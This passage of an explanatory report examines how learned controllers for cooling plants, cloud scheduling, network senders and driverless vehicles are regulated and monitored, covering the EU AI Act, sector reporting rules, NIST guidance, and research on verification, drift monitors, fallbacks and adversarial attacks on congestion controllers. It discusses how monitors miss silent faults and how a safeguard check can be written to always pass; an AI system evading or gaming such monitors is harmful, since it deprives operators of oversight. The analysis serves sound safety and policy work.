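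If an independent fallback can keep the room cool, the operator has a good argument that the learned controller is not a safety component. The operator would then have fewer legal duties because the design is safer. That is reasonable for overheating, but it also means that nobody would be required to monitor the learned controller for waste or lost reserve.

District cooling, which supplies chilled water to many buildings, counts as a heating supply under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026). A learned controller for a district cooling network would therefore be high-risk if it were a safety component and its operator were a critical entity.

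A monitor that uses AI can itself be high-risk. The draft classifies software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. The same program could fit both descriptions. The draft also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, although it acknowledges that the model's errors could affect grid stability. An operator could therefore face more duties for a learned anomaly detector than for the learned forecaster whose effects the detector monitors.

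### Vehicles, medical devices and aircraft

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to road vehicles, aircraft and machinery, which have their own safety laws. The amended Act instead relies on later changes to those laws. New rules for industrial robots and other machinery must apply by August 2028 and reflect the Act's articles on logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. Aviation regulators must take into account only the Act's technical requirements, which include logging but not post-market monitoring or incident reports.

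Aviation already has strict reporting rules of its own, however, and so do the other sectors:

| Rules | Who monitors what | Plan before release | What they must report, and how soon | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on automated driving, as amended in 2025 | companies that the order names track crashes | no | the most serious crashes within five days, others monthly | yes |
| EU approval rules for driverless vehicles (2022) | manufacturers track safety in service | yes, as part of a safety management system that authorities audit | safety-critical events, and regular summaries | yes |
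| EU Medical Device Regulation | manufacturers track safety and performance | yes | serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 or two for the gravest | yes |
| US medical device reporting rules | manufacturers track deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | only if the regulator requires one | within 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed | yes |
| EU aviation rules | manufacturers, airlines and their staff track safety occurrences | manufacturers need a system for collecting and analysing reports | within 72 hours | yes |

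The American driving order comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The order covers crashes, so it doesn't apply when a car only stops and blocks a street. The 1,593 prolonged stops by Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut became known largely through state and city records. A federal regulator relying only on crash reports could have missed them entirely.

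The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use, so the maker of a surgical robot will have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the EU's medical device rules. To limit duplication, the Act allows manufacturers to combine the monitoring plans that the two sets of rules require, and it exempts medical devices from most of its incident reporting.

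The device rules also require trend reporting. A manufacturer must choose a statistical method in advance and tell the authorities about any statistically significant rise in minor incidents that could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. This resembles a drift test, but on incident counts instead of the model's inputs. For example, if an insulin pump uses a learned model to set doses and users normally report 10 minor incidents a month, a month with 20 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, assuming incidents are independent. The manufacturer would then have good reason to investigate.

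American law has a separate procedure for planned changes to a model. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future modifications and how the company will test them. Once the plan is approved, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits a controller that engineers retrain regularly, but it doesn't cover drift in the patients or sensors. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends monitoring for data drift but does not require it.

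Aviation goes furthest in requiring people to find causes. Large aircraft carry flight recorders, and independent investigators examine serious accidents. In the EU, an organization that finds a safety risk after reporting an occurrence must normally send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and final results within three months. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning addresses drift by recommending checks that a model's inputs stay within the conditions for which engineers designed it.

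### NIST's guidance

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends monitoring an AI system's behaviour in production and planning for incidents, recovery and shutdown. It sets no alarm thresholds or reporting deadlines.

In March 2026, NIST published a report on how far practice had come. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories:

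| Category | Question | Possible check on a cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| functionality | does the system still work as intended? | prediction errors and control effort |
| operations | is its service consistent? | late or missing commands |
| human factors | can people understand it, and is its output good? | whether the engineer on call can interpret an alarm |
| security | can attackers misuse it? | false sensor readings |
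| compliance | does it follow the rules? | whether required logs exist |
| large-scale impacts | does it benefit people more widely? | total energy and water use |

The report lists tracking drift as one purpose of monitoring and detecting drift as one of its challenges. Workshop participants also described a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. One noted that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. There would therefore be no agreed method to cite in a law that simply required drift detection. The report concentrates on generative AI, and Rao and colleagues say only that its concepts are relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Problems specific to closed loops, such as a controller that masks a fault by compensating for it, still need separate guidance.

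A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, sets continuous monitoring requirements for US government agencies' use of AI. It does not bind private operators.

### Harm, drift and diagnosis

An operator can comply with a duty to watch for harm and still miss a growing fault. If the weakening cooling plant used a high-risk controller, a monitoring plan that tracked only temperature wouldn't detect the fault until the room began to overheat. Article 72 requires the provider to analyse performance data, but it doesn't specify control effort, prediction errors or any other signal that would expose the fault earlier. Guidance and standards will determine whether a plan must include such signals, but most of them don't exist yet.

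Article 14 is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring drift detection. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This could cover drift that changes how the controller behaves, but it doesn't clearly cover harmless changes in the inputs. That limit is arguably sensible, because input tests produce many false alarms. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 addresses feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, not hidden equipment faults.

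A duty to be able to diagnose faults would be stricter still, because it would require enough sensors and records to tell a broken thermometer from a bad model release within a set time. Logging rules help, but Article 12 doesn't specify that the log must contain the model's exact inputs or the action the equipment applied, and it doesn't require extra sensors, such as a second thermometer. Even in aviation, a duty to investigate an occurrence doesn't guarantee that the evidence will identify the cause.

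### Controllers that fall outside these rules

SOL's overclocking agent, which sets server clock speeds, falls outside all the binding rules described so far. It is meant to improve performance, and a mistake would normally waste power or slow a customer's work, not injure anyone. Google's virtual-machine scheduler, LinnOS's storage model and learned network senders fall outside the rules for the same reasons. Cooling controllers in ordinary hotels and offices will usually be outside the AI Act too, because their operators are not critical entities. Operators of all these systems can use NIST's guidance, but they don't have to follow it.

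The companies that run these controllers may still have duties when a service fails. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud providers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, which can include a severe disruption of service. Providers must then send a fuller notification and, within a month of that, a final report that includes the likely root cause. If a faulty clock-speed controller took down a large cloud service, the provider might therefore have to explain the failure. The provider would have nothing to report under the directive if the controller only wasted power.

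## Should monitoring be a condition of deployment?

Few binding rules cover the learned controllers that manage cooling and computing, so operators and their customers mostly decide whether to deploy one without monitoring. Whether monitoring should be required depends on what the requirement includes and who would be harmed if the controller failed. There is a good case for requiring a tested fallback wherever a failure would matter. The case for requiring proof that engineers can diagnose faults is limited to controllers whose failure could cause serious harm or harm outsiders.

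### Four possible requirements

"Monitoring" could mean any of four requirements, and an operator can meet one without meeting the others:

| Requirement | What the operator has to show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| monitoring plan | a document listing signals, alarm thresholds and the people responsible | nothing in the document works |
| working monitors | alarms that go off when engineers feed in false readings or slow down a component | nobody can respond in time |
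| tested fallback | a forced switch under heavy load, after which the system stays within its limits | the fault remains, and nobody knows what it is |
| demonstrated diagnosis | engineers or software that correctly name injected faults within a time limit | a fault occurs that nobody thought to inject |

Diagnosis takes the most work to demonstrate. If a team correctly identifies all of 20 injected faults, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is above 86%, because a team with an 86% rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Showing a rate above 99% at the same confidence would take 299 faults without a mistake.

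Software can enforce some of these requirements. Microsoft's SOL, for example, requires developers to write its safeguard functions, so every agent built with it has monitors and a fallback of some kind. But a developer could write a performance check that always passes, so an operator would still need to inject faults to test whether the safeguards work.

### The case for a requirement

The first argument for requiring monitoring is that testing has limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a simulation is only as good as its model, and that physical tests cover a limited range of situations for a limited time. For example, the cooling controller of Zhan and colleagues broke no temperature limit in 2,000 hours of tests. If violations are independent and equally likely in every hour, a controller that breaks a limit once every 28 days on average would still have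 a 5% chance of such a record. The survey adds that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change. BCOOLER's engineers retrained it every day, so any test result soon described an older model.

A second premise is that some faults cause no obvious symptoms, as in the cooling plant that slowly loses capacity. This supports a rule that names particular signals, such as control effort, because an operator could satisfy a looser rule with a temperature alarm, which could miss such a fault.

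Monitoring added after deployment may also lack a baseline from healthy operation. Suppose an alarm goes off when the plant's control effort has risen 17 percentage points since the alarm was installed. An alarm installed in week 0, when effort is 50%, gives about 25 weeks' warning, but one installed in week 30, when effort is already 71%, gives less than seven. However, an operator who had kept the early readings could restore the original baseline, and an alarm set at a fixed 80% would not need one. This is therefore a stronger argument for keeping records from the first day than for having every alarm ready by then.

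These three premises give an operator reasons to monitor. A fourth premise, that the harm falls on others, is needed to explain why anyone else should insist on it. A company that overheats its own servers pays for the damage, but when a Waymo car blocked firefighters' way during the San Francisco power cut, the firefighters had no say in how Waymo monitored its fleet.

### Hand-written rules fail too

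Hand-written rules can also fail silently and harm outsiders, yet engineers usually face no special monitoring requirement when they release them. Saxena and colleagues note that Linux can take up to half a second to allocate one large block of memory, and can leave processor cores idle while tasks wait to run. They acknowledge that engineers hold learned policies to a stricter standard, and compare this with the standards for driverless cars, which may be safer than human drivers.

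A stricter standard does harm if it keeps a worse policy in place. According to SIGOPS, public clouds often compensate for rigid policies by buying spare capacity, which can leave as little as 10% of their resources in use. A learned policy that reduced this waste would be valuable even if it sometimes made mistakes.

One reply is to base the requirement on what a controller does, regardless of how it was made. A limit on how long a task may wait can apply to both learned and hand-written schedulers, and Saxena and colleagues say that their checks on system behaviour could cover both. Learned controllers still need a few checks of their own. Their inputs can be compared with their training data, which hand-written controllers don't have, and overnight retraining can change their behaviour without anyone editing the code. The objection therefore works against a requirement that applies only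 to learned controllers, but not against a shared requirement with a small additional duty for learned ones.

### Low stakes and weak monitors

Another objection is that many controllers don't do enough harm to justify the cost of monitoring. Khilji and colleagues rate cloud-control tasks by how risky a wrong action is and how easily operators can reverse it. They rate load balancing as low-risk and easy to reverse, and moving services between machines as high-risk and hard to reverse. They also observe that reinforcement learning's most credible results are in load balancing and simple scaling, where conventional rules already work well. In those tasks, the gain from learning may be too small to pay for much monitoring. If a learned load balancer saves $500 a month, a weekly false alarm that takes an engineer half an hour at $100 an hour uses up more than 40% of the savings.

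This is a good argument against requiring diagnosis or an on-call engineer for such controllers, but a weaker one against requiring an automatic switch to the fallback, which doesn't need anyone to respond.

A weak monitor could also do harm by giving false assurance, because a team that trusts it might test less carefully or release a riskier model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitoring gives limited protection if it detects a problem too late, or if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. The robot experiments described earlier show that a monitor can score well while giving little useful warning.

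The remedy is to require evidence that the monitor works. Someone other than its developers could inject faults at times the developers don't know, count how many the monitor misses, and then run it on a month of healthy data to count false alarms. A monitor that failed would not count towards the requirement. A good result would cover only the kinds of fault the testers chose, so the fallback should also have a simple trigger, such as a temperature limit, that works when the main monitor misses something.

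### Formal checks during training

Perhaps engineers should instead spend the effort on proving, before release, that a controller behaves well. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of a system, later renamed *Canopy*, that does this for network senders. A sender's congestion window limits how much data it can have in transit. Canopy builds on Orca, a learned controller that can change the window chosen by the hand-written CUBIC algorithm to between a quarter and four times its size. In one test, Orca repeatedly cut the window to below 50 when CUBIC had chosen more than 100, and left much of the link unused.

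Canopy's developers write down properties that the controller should satisfy. One states that the window must not grow after a period of long queueing delays, and must not shrink after a period of short ones. Another states that a 5% error in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%. A verifier then takes a whole range of possible delays and calculates a range that is certain to contain every window the neural network could choose. The score for a property is

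$$D = \frac{\text{size of the part of the calculated range that the property allows}}{\text{size of the calculated range}}$$

Suppose that, after long delays, the window could change by anything from −30 to +10 packets. The property allows only the part from −30 to 0, so $D$ is 30/40, or 0.75. A score of 1 is a proof that the property holds for the whole range of delays. Training then maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,R + \lambda\,R_{\text{verifier}}$$

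where $R$ is the ordinary reward for good performance, $R_{\text{verifier}}$ adds up the scores and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The controller thus earns partial credit for coming closer to a proof.

To evaluate the new controller, the researchers divided the range of delays into 50 parts at each step. On average, it provably satisfied the first property on 54% to 75% of the parts, compared with 14% to 44% for Orca. On links with large buffers, its 95th-percentile delays were 29% to 78% shorter than Orca's, but it used 7.5% less bandwidth on the most variable links. When the researchers trained it for the second property and added random measurement errors of up to 5%, its bandwidth use fell by at most 2%, while Orca's fell by up to 18%.

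These are large improvements, but a quarter to almost half of the parts still had no proof. Some of those may be safe anyway, because the calculated range is wider than the true one. Training was also almost five times slower. The properties cover one decision at a time, so they can't include a requirement such as a sender recovering within ten seconds of an outage. Each proof is also about the measurements the controller receives, so if a measurement is wrong by more than the assumed error, the controller can do the wrong thing even though the proof is valid.

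### Bounds that need live measurements

Galileo, which Saxena, Vipat and colleagues, in *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices*, designed for cloud services made up of many components, uses statistical estimates instead of proofs. It asks how long requests would take if conditions became somewhat worse than they are now. In its model, a component that can process $\mu$ requests a second and receives $\lambda$ takes an average of

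$$\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

seconds per request. With $\mu=100$ and $\lambda=60$, that is 25 milliseconds. If the component slows by 5% and receives 5% more requests, the average rises to 31 milliseconds. If both changes are 20%, it rises to 125 milliseconds. A controller that looks only at the current delay would miss how close the service is to trouble.

Measuring these rates for every component would take a lot of resources, so Galileo estimates the effect of worse conditions from the delays that users experience. It makes ten small changes to the controller's settings, waits 20 seconds after each and records how the delays change. If the estimated 99th-percentile delay after a proposed action would exceed the SLO, Galileo substitutes a safer action, such as allocating more processor cores. It penalises such proposals during training and continues to check proposals after deployment.

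With a learned autoscaler, Galileo reduced SLO violations by 98% to 99% on a test hotel-booking application and by 49% to 76% on a test social network, using up to 22% more processor cores. Results were more mixed for a learned controller that limits how many requests a service accepts. Violations fell by up to 6% on the hotel application and up to 60% on the social network, but the average rate of accepted requests also fell, by 40% and 35% respectively. Some of the improvement therefore came from turning away more users' requests.

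The estimates were at least as high as the worst delay observed in similar conditions in 93% to 97% of cases when conditions varied by up to 5%, and in 75% to 93% when they varied by up to 20%. The researchers excluded periods with drastic changes in traffic, and the method does not cover crashed components. Galileo is a poor argument for replacing monitoring with verification, because it needs live measurements to work and is itself a monitor with a fallback when in service.

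### Adversarial tests

Engineers can also search for a controller's weaknesses before release, as REGUARD does. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, trained an RL program to make network senders waste bandwidth, and used it on both learned and hand-written senders. In one set of tests, the program could falsify a sender's estimate of the shortest round-trip time by up to 50%. In another, it varied the link's bandwidth, with a limit on how abruptly. The table shows how far bandwidth use fell, in percentage points:

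| Sender | Type | False measurements | Hostile bandwidth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | learned | 3 | 7 |
| Orca | learned | 8 | 12 |
| TCP Vegas | hand-written | 11 | 17 |
| BBR | hand-written | 15 | not tested |
| TCP Illinois | hand-written | not tested | 18 |
| CUBIC | hand-written | not tested | 19 |
| TCP LP | hand-written | not tested | 30 |

The learned senders lost less in both tests, which supports the objection that hand-written rules deserve scrutiny too. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly the learned senders responded to changes in bandwidth. After Orca trained on some of the hostile conditions, its bandwidth use in one hostile test rose from 85% to 92%, but its average queueing delay in ordinary simulated conditions grew from 14 to 21 milliseconds.

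"More robust" has a narrow meaning here, because the program's only goal was to reduce bandwidth use. Canopy had the longest average queueing delay of the six senders in every hostile bandwidth test. In the test designed against CUBIC, Canopy's delay was 79 milliseconds, compared with 44 for CUBIC. All the tests ran on an emulated link and changed only bandwidth and one measurement.

Test results from before release may not be reliable. Yang and colleagues found shorter delays for their controller, Canopy, than for Orca, but in Chen and colleagues' undisturbed tests Canopy's average delay was 19 milliseconds and Orca's was 4. The two teams may have tested differently trained models. A company that attacked only its own new controller could also miss the worst case, because the conditions that reduced Orca's bandwidth use most were ones that the program had designed against TCP Illinois.

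Verification and adversarial tests can let engineers fix faults before release that monitoring would otherwise have to catch in service. For fast, dangerous systems, this may prevent more harm than any alarm. But these methods can't detect a sensor failure that happens after release, such as a broken thermometer. An operator with good pre-release evidence could reasonably run fewer monitors, but would still need a fallback and some check on the sensors.

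### A release gate, a contract term or a law

A release gate is a company's own rule that blocks a new controller until it passes certain tests. The company can revise it within days and use confidential data, but managers who want the release can also waive it. Before running any test with a disturbance, Khilji and colleagues wrote down the comparison controller, the size of the disturbance, the measure of success and the result that would count against their prediction. A company that recorded the same details in advance would find it harder to explain away a bad result. The researchers also recommend comparing learned controllers with the ones operators actually use, since a weak comparison controller had made one autoscaler look far better than it was.

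A contract term suits a customer who buys control as a service. For example, the owner of a data centre could require its supplier to keep two years of logs, let the owner switch to the fallback at any time, and repeat a test with injected faults each spring. The terms can be tailored to the equipment, but they protect only the people who sign, and a small customer may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

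A law can protect people who are not party to any agreement, such as other road users. But legislators must cover many kinds of system at once and have no agreed monitoring method to cite. A written plan is the easiest requirement to inspect but the weakest evidence of safety. A law could instead require a result, such as a demonstration that the fallback keeps the system within its limits, and let operators choose the method. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a scale from T0 to T5 for rating how well evidence supports a robot's deployment. The scale is meant for comparison, not certification, and each rating applies only to a particular system, task and environment.

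### A cache, a cooling plant and a vehicle

The arguments lead to different requirements for controllers with different stakes:

| | Learned cache | Cooling plant | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| who bears the harm | mostly the operator | the operator and its customers | passengers and strangers |
| monitoring plan | a short note | yes | yes, and open to the regulator |
| working monitors | one automatic check | yes, including control effort | yes, in each car and across the fleet |
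| tested fallback | yes | yes, with several rooms on a hot day | yes, with many cars at once |
| demonstrated diagnosis | no | for common faults | yes |
| best form | release gate | release gate, plus a contract if customers' servers are at risk | law |

A cache keeps copies of popular data in fast storage, and a learned cache uses a model to decide which copies to discard. Suppose it takes 1 millisecond to fetch an item from the cache and 10 milliseconds from the database behind it. If the cache answers 80% of requests instead of 90%, the average delay rises from 1.9 to 2.8 milliseconds. Software can try a simple rule on a small sample of requests and turn the model off if the rule does better. Nobody needs to know why the model got worse, so the objection about cost is a good reason not to require diagnosis. But the same change doubles the share of requests that reach the database, from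 10% to 20%. If the database can't handle that many, a slightly worse cache causes an outage, and the operator should treat it as a high-stakes controller.

For the cooling plant, the strongest arguments are those about silent faults and missing baselines, so the operator should record control effort from the first day. Engineers could also use a check like Canopy's to verify that the controller never slows the fans when the room is above 26°C and getting warmer. Such a proof assumes that the thermometer is right, so before release the team should show that it can distinguish between a false reading, a clogged filter and a bad model. The first two faults would also affect the old hand-written rules, so the same test makes sense for those rules.

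A driverless vehicle can injure people who never chose to rely on it, which is the best argument for legally requiring monitoring. Testing can also miss rare faults. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours of driving has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a 1,000-hour test, but a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter it about three times a day. Fleet-wide monitoring can find such faults, but an alarm may come too late for the first car affected, so verification before release deserves more weight for vehicles than for a cooling plant.

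The fallback is also harder to design. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that no single response is always safe, since stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A stopped car can block an ambulance. Diagnosis matters because many cars run the same model. If one car brakes for no reason, the company has to find out whether the cause is a dirty sensor on that car or a fault in the shared model before deciding whether to take one car or all 3,000 off the road.
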